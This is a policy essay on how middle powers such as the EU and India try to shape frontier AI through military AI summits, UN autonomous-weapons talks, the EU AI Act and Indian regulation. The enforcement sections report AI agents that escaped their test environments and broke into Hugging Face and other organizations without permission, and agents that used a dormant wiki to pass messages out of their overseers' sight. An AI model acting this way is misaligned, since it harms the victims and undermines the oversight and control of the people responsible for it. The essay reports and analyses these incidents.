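If each premise had a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about an 8% chance of being true. Someone who expects fast progress will put the number higher. Even an 8% risk of losing national independence is large, so a government can think the argument is probably wrong and still want to prepare for that risk.

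It is much less clear what preparing would involve. Forethought wants middle powers to insist that their militaries get access comparable to that of American forces. It thinks they need a credible alternative if Washington refuses, and that the only one is to turn to China. Most democracies would struggle to make this threat believable, especially India, which has a disputed border with China and fought a deadly clash there in 2020.

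As a second safeguard, Forethought suggests that middle powers should press for a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States attack or subjugate them. Forethought acknowledges an obvious difficulty. If the US government could retrain the AI, switch it off or build another, the refusal would offer little protection. If the government could do none of these, it would have permanently handed over military power to a machine. Checking that the arrangement was secure would be more like predicting the winner of a civil war than testing a product.

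A more modest version is easier to imagine, in which middle powers ask the United States to disclose how developers intend its government's most powerful AI to behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Forethought recommends starting early, because middle powers will lose bargaining power as the United States pulls ahead.

### Why civilian AI laws exempt defense

The EU's AI Act gives Europe most of its authority over AI developers, but Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Act's preamble adds that international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a treaty also open to countries outside Europe, excludes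 national defense as well. India had no general AI law, and therefore no military exemption from one, when it published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025.

The exclusion depends on how a system is used. If a German company sells the same image-recognition system to a railway and an army, only the railway's version has to comply with the Act. If the army later lends its version to the civilian police, the Act may apply to that version too. The developer of a general-purpose model sold to European businesses still has duties under the Act, even if soldiers also use the model. So the EU can ask the developer of a frontier model to assess the model's risks before release, but the Act gives it no authority over an officer who uses the model to choose targets.

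Where no law limits military use of AI, the only limits may be those the developer writes into its contract. In early 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in its dealings with the Pentagon, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. Forethought describes the American government's response to the surveillance limit as a threat to destroy the company. An allied army that buys the same model has no say in what the limits are and no guarantee that they will survive the next dispute.

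### The REAIM summits

In 2023, two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, tried to fill part of the gap by starting a series of summits called REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain". *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, compares the results. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first document, in The Hague. More than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. In February 2026, 85 states attended the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, but by the end of the month only 40 had endorsed its document, *Pathways to Action*. Neither the United States nor China had done so.

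A few more signed later. On its website, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 signatories to the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. India is not on the list and did not endorse the two earlier documents either, while Pakistan endorsed this one. Five EU members are also missing: Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia.

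*REAIM Pathways to Action* commits its signatories to little. It isn't legally binding, and it opens by recognizing that responsible military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". A commission of experts set up through the summits made five main recommendations in 2025. According to RSIS, the states adopted two of them, to ground military AI in law and ethics and to have national policies that keep humans responsible. They left out the proposals for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts to help countries that lack their own.

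RSIS attributes part of the loss of support to worse relations between the United States and both China and Europe, where the possible annexation of Greenland was causing alarm. It rejects the explanation that the United Nations had taken over the subject, since the Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the UN's resolutions on military AI. The summit ended without a host or date for a fourth.

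The United States and China both signed a statement about military AI at the 2023 REAIM summit, which they might not have done without a Dutch invitation. By the test of influence used here, this changed what they declared, but no public evidence shows that it led either of them to delay, redesign or withdraw a weapon.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions on these weapons by majority vote, but they aren't binding.

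Austria and its partners therefore took the question to the Assembly. A committee approved the first resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed. Indian diplomats have long argued that a binding treaty is premature and that the CCW is the right place for the talks, partly because the main military powers belong to it. The committee approved a second resolution in 2024 by 161 votes to 3.

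India and the United States appear to have swapped positions by the Assembly's vote in December 2025. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 164 states in favor and six against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Seven abstained, including China, Poland and Turkey. India neither opposed nor abstained, so it either voted in favor or did not vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists India among the states that explained their votes in committee, which makes a vote in favor more likely.

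India probably hadn't changed its mind about a treaty. The 2025 resolution, which its diplomats could accept, had dropped part of what they had objected to. It asked the CCW, India's preferred forum, to complete a set of elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and it didn't plan more consultations in New York, where the Assembly had arranged talks that May. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, called the text modest in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and regretted that it did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating immediately.

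The table compares several states' positions. Some entries are less definite than others because the UN's summary of the votes names only the states that opposed or abstained. The last column covers a third text, also from December 2025, in which the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that include AI.

| State | REAIM document, 2026 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 |
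|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Endorsed | Sponsored | Not against |
| Germany | Endorsed | In favor or absent | Not against |
| France | Endorsed | In favor or absent | Against |
| United Kingdom | Endorsed | In favor or absent | Against |
| Poland | Not endorsed | Abstained | Not against |
| India | Not endorsed | In favor or absent | Abstained |
| China | Not endorsed | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Not endorsed | Against | Against |

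Britain and France did not support the resolution on nuclear command, although both had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They were apparently willing to make the promise themselves but did not want the Assembly to demand it. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, and thinks such states don't want anyone to put conditions on how they use their arsenals.

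The main European states also disagree with each other about a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since at least 2022, France and Germany have supported banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. Britain has generally said that existing law is enough, if states apply it properly. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a binding agreement soonest, and formed a group with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to pursue one.

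In September 2026, all 128 parties to the CCW agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Netherlands chaired the talks, and its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his country had helped shape the text. The philanthropic group Lex International still counted India among the main opponents of negotiations at that point, along with the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

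The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections.

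On 21 November, after five days, the conference agreed that government experts should "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, but the states postponed that decision until it is drafted.

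Thöni called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni has a point, because Washington and Moscow could each have stopped the drafting and didn't. Dutch and Swiss diplomats, and the states that kept demanding a treaty, probably deserve some of the credit. But the superpowers conceded little. They agreed to two more years of work on a text that either can still block, and their armies can keep developing and using whatever they like in the meantime.

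Even a binding treaty might not cover much of what frontier AI does in war. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The software in a small attack drone has to run on a cheap chip, often without a radio link, so it is usually a specialized model rather than a frontier one. A large language model is more likely to be used in a headquarters, to help sort reports and propose targets. If an officer approves each strike, the system probably falls outside the talks, even if the officer has only seconds to check its work. The AI Act doesn't cover such a system either. REAIM's principles do, but they are voluntary.

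### Does wanting military AI weaken the case for limits?

Critics could say that Europe and India will never restrain other countries' military AI because they want it too much themselves. This criticism has some merit. The seven states that led the push for a treaty have no nuclear weapons, and most are far from any likely war. One of them, Panama, has no army. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all border Russia or Belarus, and none endorsed the REAIM document. All four have also withdrawn from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which suggests that they object to giving up any weapon that might help against a Russian invasion.

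Other cases don't fit so well. Ukraine endorsed the REAIM document while using AI-guided drones in a war. Finland, which left the mine treaty, also endorsed the document. South Korea co-founded the summits although it has a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbor and a large arms industry. States that want military AI are evidently willing to support rules on using it responsibly, but they are much more reluctant to accept a rule that could take a weapon away from them. The nuclear vote shows that this reluctance can extend to a rule they already claim to follow.

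Having military AI can also make a state's proposals more useful. A government that has tested a targeting system knows how often it makes mistakes and how long an officer needs to catch them. It also has something to offer in return for restraint by others. If Austria promises not to build autonomous weapons, Russia gains little. A similar promise from France or India would matter more, but they would also give up more by making it, and neither is likely to do so unless its rivals do the same.

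Dependence on American suppliers may limit middle powers more than a lack of ambition does. NATO could make renewal of its Maven contract conditional on Palantir providing a record of every target the system proposed and how long an officer spent checking it. If Palantir then built the same record into the system it sells to the Pentagon, its European customers would have changed how the United States uses AI in war, without a treaty. There is little public evidence that any buyer has achieved this. A headquarters that has reorganized its work around Maven also could not credibly threaten to end the contract unless it had a replacement ready.

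## Regulating access to the European market

The EU can set conditions by law for every company that wants to sell an AI model to its 450 million people, whereas a buyer such as NATO can only put conditions in its own contracts. The AI Act does this for general-purpose models, wherever the developer trained them, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues compared, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate such models.

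### What the Act requires of developers

The Act defines a general-purpose model only in words, so in July 2025 the Commission added a rough numerical test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-weight models are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk.

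The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 200 billion parameters on the same data takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies.

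The threshold misses some strong models because the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to ability. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, activates only part of its network for each token and needed about a third of 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put at least one of Mistral's models above the European threshold, so it covers a French company that California's does not. The Act lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computing suggests, and it lets the European Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in such a designation.

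A developer that knows it is training a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission. It must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

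### The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework that states which risks it would find unacceptable and what it would do about them. Before it releases a model in the EU, it sends a report with its test results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In most cases it must also let independent evaluators test the model. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five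 days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. As with the Seoul commitments, companies choose their own risk thresholds, but under the Code a regulator can tell them that the thresholds are too loose.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of full signatories in August 2025. Meta refused to sign anything, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Its choice is a little surprising because few people regard xAI as a cautious company, but it may have expected the safety rules to be less burdensome than the copyright rules.

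In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards were late and companies said they could not prepare in time. The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for applications that come from the same company as the underlying model, so OpenAI deals with one regulator for both ChatGPT and the model behind it. It might otherwise have faced authorities in 27 countries.

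In the Omnibus, the EU agreed to postpone rules that mostly burden European businesses and hospitals, but not the duties on general-purpose models, which mostly burden American developers.

### Fines and other powers

The AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice".

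The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum $393 million. A decision in 2027 would use revenue for 2026, which will be much higher. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, so its maximum would be about $12 billion if the Commission counts the whole group.

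Withdrawal is the more frightening penalty, but it would hurt Europeans too. Ordering OpenAI's main model off the market would affect European companies roughly as Washington's order affected Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Politicians who had just complained about Washington's power to cut off access to AI models would have to defend Europe's use of a similar power. Developers know that the Commission would probably order a withdrawal only if a model were plainly dangerous.

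### When European rules spread

The EU has often changed what companies do in other countries without asking those countries' governments. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, and gave five conditions for it:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and resources to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
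- Companies can't escape them by moving, because they depend on where the customers are.
- It is cheaper for a company to follow the rules everywhere than to treat Europe separately.

The AI Act meets most of these conditions, though the regulator's capacity is open to doubt. Before the new powers began, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. A panel of 60 outside experts supports the safety staff, but its members have other jobs.

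The last condition causes most of the disagreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit from the EU. A new safety measure costs $60 million a year, and maintaining a separate model for the rest of the world would cost another $40 million. The company will apply the measure everywhere unless doing so would reduce its profit outside the EU by more than $40 million. If customers elsewhere dislike the measure so much that the company would lose $200 million, it will keep two models. It will leave the EU only if keeping one model and keeping two would each cost more than $1 billion.

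Schwab and colleagues summarize an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI developers, by this calculation, have little reason to apply EU rules worldwide. When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, many companies had to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data. After that, running a second, weaker system for other countries made little sense. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, with full risk assessments for European customers and the legal minimum for everyone else. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

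Iradukunda (2025), whom the same paper cites, thinks the Code is already the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model rather than the products built on it, and customizing a model for each market is expensive.

Both descriptions fit some of what the Code asks for:

| Measure | Can a company take it for Europe only? |
|---|---|
| Documents and incident reports for the AI Office | Yes, at little extra cost |
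| Tests before release | Hardly, since the results are valid everywhere, but it can release the model elsewhere before the tests are finished |
| Protection against theft | No, because a thief who copies the model in Texas has the European version too |
| Changes in training | Only if it maintains two models |
| Filters and monitoring while people use the model | Yes, by the user's location |

Iradukunda's argument is strongest for protection against theft, but developers already have good commercial reasons to protect their models. It is weaker for filters, because online services routinely treat countries differently. A developer can also avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta has done this since 2024 with some of its open-weight models that process images. The license for those models excludes companies based in the EU.

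Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, agrees with Iradukunda on this point. He thinks it is infeasible to develop wholly separate AI products for different markets, so a condition for selling in Europe becomes in effect a rule about development. But he thinks European regulation will fail for political reasons.

### What developers have changed

The clearest case in which a European regulator changed a frontier developer's product predates the AI Act. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italians and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their personal data for training. In the same week, it gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of its training data. OpenAI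 may have planned this setting before the order, because business customers wanted it too, but the timing suggests that the order at least brought it forward. OpenAI kept the age check and the form local and offered the setting worldwide, roughly as the cost argument implies.

There is less evidence that the AI Act has changed what developers do. All the leading American developers now have a safety framework, as the Code requires, but Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the Act came into force in August 2024. Several other companies followed because they had promised to in Seoul.

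Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so either law could be the reason a company has published or improved its framework since then. The AI Act goes further in some respects, because it requires companies to reduce the risks and lets a regulator examine the model, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose their own plans and follow them.

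The training-data summaries are a better test, because developers had little wish to publish them. Many companies gave only cursory information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In August 2026 the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules. So for the first year, when the duty existed but the Commission could not yet punish anyone, many developers largely ignored a rule they disliked. (California has required its own training-data disclosures since January 2026, which will make later improvements hard to attribute as well.)

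Incident reports provide the best evidence that the Act has made a difference. In July 2026, OpenAI notified the AI Office that its AI agents had hacked another company. The public announcement is weak evidence of the Act's effect, because the victim had already disclosed the attack and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. But without a European law, an American company would have had little apparent reason to notify an office in Brussels. SB 53 might not have required a report. It covers "critical safety incidents", a category that Schwab and colleagues note has no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. The EU meets the test of influence used here because it changed what a developer disclosed and to whom.

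OpenAI made a much bigger change after the same incident. It stopped developing and testing its advanced models for two weeks and introduced stricter monitoring, according to OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. The summary doesn't connect the pause with the EU, and the pause was public by 19 August, five days before the AI Office sent its first formal questions to any developer. OpenAI also had plenty of reasons of its own to pause after its AI broke into another company's computers.

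No developer appears to have said publicly that it retrained a model, abandoned it or delayed its release worldwide because of the AI Act. Some may have made such changes during confidential talks with the AI Office, but neither the companies nor the Commission would have had much reason to publish them.

### The first enforcement test

The first serious test of the Act's model rules began with the hack that OpenAI reported. Models OpenAI was testing had left their isolated environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic later said that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests.

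The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

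In September, outside researchers revealed two more cases involving OpenAI's agents. In one, the agents had used a dormant German wiki for two months to pass messages to one another. In the other, researchers said agents had targeted a public software registry, but OpenAI said it had used the registry only for harmless tasks. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company formally reported neither case to the AI Office. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesman who confirmed that a report on the wiki had arrived but did not say when OpenAI sent it.

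The Act doesn't say clearly how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applied. But a regulator who wants early warning of misbehaving AI would surely want to hear about such a case. Reporting also works only if the developer notices the incident, and in both of these cases outsiders made the incident public.

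OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies about the attacks. The Commission's panel of experts held a special meeting about loss of control the same day. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

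On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Any fine is probably many months away. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, under which a company can see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings in writing.

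### Does the Act cover a company's own tests?

The companies' best legal defense is Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. The incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released.

The Commission has several possible answers, and none is conclusive:

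- One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the European Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for smaller technology companies, points out. OpenAI therefore had duties for at least that model, though it can reply that the other one did most of the damage.
- The Act also applies to a model that a developer uses only inside its own company, according to a legal analysis by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI for dangerous behavior. But the same analysis puts experiments before any such use outside the Act, so this helps only if the agents were doing real work for the company.
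- The exclusion doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions". Agents that break into a real company have certainly reached the real world, but the Act's definition of such testing seems to mean planned trials, and nobody planned these.
- Some duties begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission while it is still training a model with systemic risk. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

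*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in the future. Herbosch sits on the Commission's expert panel, so even an adviser to the regulator thinks the law has a gap. OpenAI could also object that, although its duties began in August 2025, the breach happened a few weeks before the Commission could impose fines.

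Developers often use and test a frontier model internally for months before releasing it. If the exclusion covers all of that time, the EU can regulate what OpenAI sells in Berlin but not what it does in its San Francisco laboratory, even when that work affects a server in Berlin. If the Commission wins this dispute, it could require better isolation of test environments. That would be a strong case of the Brussels effect, because companies don't test a model separately for each market.

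### Leicht's case against regulating from abroad

Leicht argues that such victories are no longer possible. He concedes that the Code's safety chapter is "a very effective implementation tool", but doubts that the EU will enforce it once it becomes a real burden. A developer that finds a rule too annoying can appeal to the American government, which can threaten Europe with retaliation.

He argues that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." In his view, the GDPR succeeded because hardly anyone was paying attention. Mid-level officials negotiated the details, and companies had adapted to the rules before politicians in Washington took much notice. AI is now a major political issue, and American officials watch closely for foreign rules that bind their technology companies. He expects a Democratic administration to be little more welcoming of such rules.

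Recent events support part of this. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules or taxes hurt American companies. That December, his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. These disputes were about platforms and taxes, but the same officials in Brussels would have to decide whether to fine an AI developer such as OpenAI.

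A threat of retaliation can weaken a rule even if the EU never repeals it. Suppose a safety measure would cost OpenAI $60 million, and the company sees a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine if it does nothing. Based on its 2025 revenue, the expected fine is about $39 million, so ignoring the rule looks cheaper. If the chance is one in five, the expected fine is $79 million and complying looks cheaper. The US government can therefore weaken the rule without stopping every fine, as long as it makes the Commission hesitate often enough for developers to take the risk.

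Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. American critics of AI safety can present it as a European import, and governments that openly try to constrain the United States through their own laws make it harder to agree on treaties later. He adds that middle powers would be using scarce bargaining power for a benefit the whole world shares. He would rather they prepare for the misuse of AI and its effects on their economies.

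The most direct reply to Leicht is that the EU is enforcing the rules anyway. It sent its formal requests after the tariff threats and the travel ban, and both companies answered. This is only weak evidence against him, since he predicts trouble when enforcement becomes burdensome, and answering questions takes little effort. Schwab and colleagues think the published evidence is not yet enough to settle the matter.

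American politics may also be changing. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. But Congress doesn't control tariff threats from day to day, and members who want to regulate AI won't necessarily want the EU to do it.

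Leicht doubts that the Act adds enough to SB 53 to justify the effort, and on published safety plans that is a fair challenge. But SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, hundreds of times less than OpenAI's maximum fine in Europe. It also may not last, because Trump ordered his administration in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. Neither can repeal a European law, so the AI Act is a useful backup even where it duplicates California's.

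His argument about the national interest has looked weaker since the summer. A rule that keeps badly supervised AI agents out of European computers protects Europeans first, so it would be strange to call it a sacrifice for the rest of the world. Public attention might help the regulator, because a government that retaliated would have to defend a company whose AI had broken into other people's systems. Pour Demain and other civil society groups have urged EU leaders to use the full range of the Commission's powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also want the AI Office to be able to verify developers' claims independently, since many of the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves.

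An order requiring OpenAI to change how it isolates its tests would fairly test Leicht's prediction. The change would cost the company money and slow its research in California, giving it a strong reason to ask Washington for help.

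## India's route: light regulation, public computing and the New Delhi summit

India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but unlike the EU, it does not require developers to test their models. Until mid-2026 its government relied on guidelines, subsidized computing and diplomacy. It is now preparing an AI law but has not yet published what the law would require of companies such as OpenAI.

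### Guidelines and one binding instrument

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published India's AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The guidelines set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). One principle, "innovation over restraint", favors responsible innovation over caution when other considerations are equal. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring the guidelines.

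A month later the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, because existing laws already covered most of the harm. Fraud law, for example, still applies when the fraudster uses a cloned voice. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told parliament that the new data protection law applies to AI apps and models (Republic World's *AI Apps, AI Models Covered Under Latest Personal Data Protection Law* (2025)). Regulators of individual industries can add the rules their own sector needs. The telecom regulator issued draft guidelines on 30 October 2026 that build on the seven principles, according to Rai's *TRAI & AI* (2026). Vaishnaw also thought it was too early for a single AI law. "Technology should be allowed to evolve first", he said in Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*, and he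 wanted researchers to build tools such as deepfake detectors in the meantime.

These arguments are reasonable for harm that someone causes by using AI, but weaker for frontier models. A law against hacking applies only after the hack, and none of the existing laws requires a developer to check a model before releasing it. Neither the banking regulator nor the telecom regulator is responsible for a model that finds flaws in both industries' software.

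The government did once try to require companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models in India, in March 2024, but it withdrew the order after sharp criticism, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A few days before the order, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law because its Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Modi. Google soon stopped Gemini from answering questions about India's election. But the company had already announced similar limits for the American election, so Indian pressure was at most part of the reason.

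The 2026 amendments to India's IT Rules are the only binding Indian instrument in the survey by Schwab and colleagues that reaches general-purpose AI. They took effect on 20 February and cover realistic sound, images and video made with AI, but not text. Services that let people create such material must block some illegal kinds, including non-consensual sexual images, and label the rest. Platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order, down from 36. A company that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbor, which protects it from legal liability for what its users post.

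The amendments affect how ChatGPT responds when someone in Delhi asks for a picture, but a company can add labels and filters only for Indian users. It is also unclear whether a chatbot has any safe harbor protection to lose. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told parliament this depends on the service and what the AI does in it.

India isn't unusually lenient in regulating AI. Across the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and prohibitions restrict what people do with AI nearly four times as often as they restrict what a system can do.

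### The planned AI law

The government changed its mind during 2026. In April it set up a group of ministries to coordinate AI policy, and officials expected it to push for a single legal framework for every company offering AI in India, including language model developers (Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). By 11 June Vaishnaw was calling for a new law because the IT Act dated from 2000 and AI had little in common with the world of that time (Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*).

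Washington's order to Anthropic came a day later, so the cut-off can't have been the original reason, but it gave Indian officials a new argument. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, pointed out in July that the United States, which had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to frontier models itself (Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026)).

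Frontier developers have so far influenced India's AI rules more than the reverse. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. It would cover safety, security and skills, and industry would have a key role in regulation (Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026)). Two weeks later he said the risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). The ministry had still not released the paper on 6 December, and cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason for the delay (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

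### Shared computing and Indian models

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved about ₹104 billion (roughly $1.1 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program. The Mission pays part of the cost when researchers and start-ups rent chips from private data centers. The government's press office, PIB, says the Mission's pool contains over 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. By late July 2026, the government had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 projects, Nadkarni reports.

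That is only about ten days of computing for the whole pool. If every hour came from an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, at typical efficiency (about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second), all 237 projects together would get about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train one model slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. India has enough chips for many small projects but no public cluster for a very large one. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections to one another, and the pool mixes different chips in many companies' data centers. If the pool were 38,000 H100s working together, it would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations within 100 days.

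The Mission has picked proposals for 12 large and eight small language models. The best-known developer is Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru that launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the February summit. The larger one activates about 10 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

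Models like these can replace foreign ones for tasks that depend more on the local language than on difficult reasoning. A farmer who phones to ask about a subsidy in Marathi needs good speech recognition and a correct answer from a government database. A small model on an Indian server can provide both cheaply, and the US government can't switch it off remotely. These models are unlikely to replace Claude for an IT exporter whose foreign clients want complicated software.

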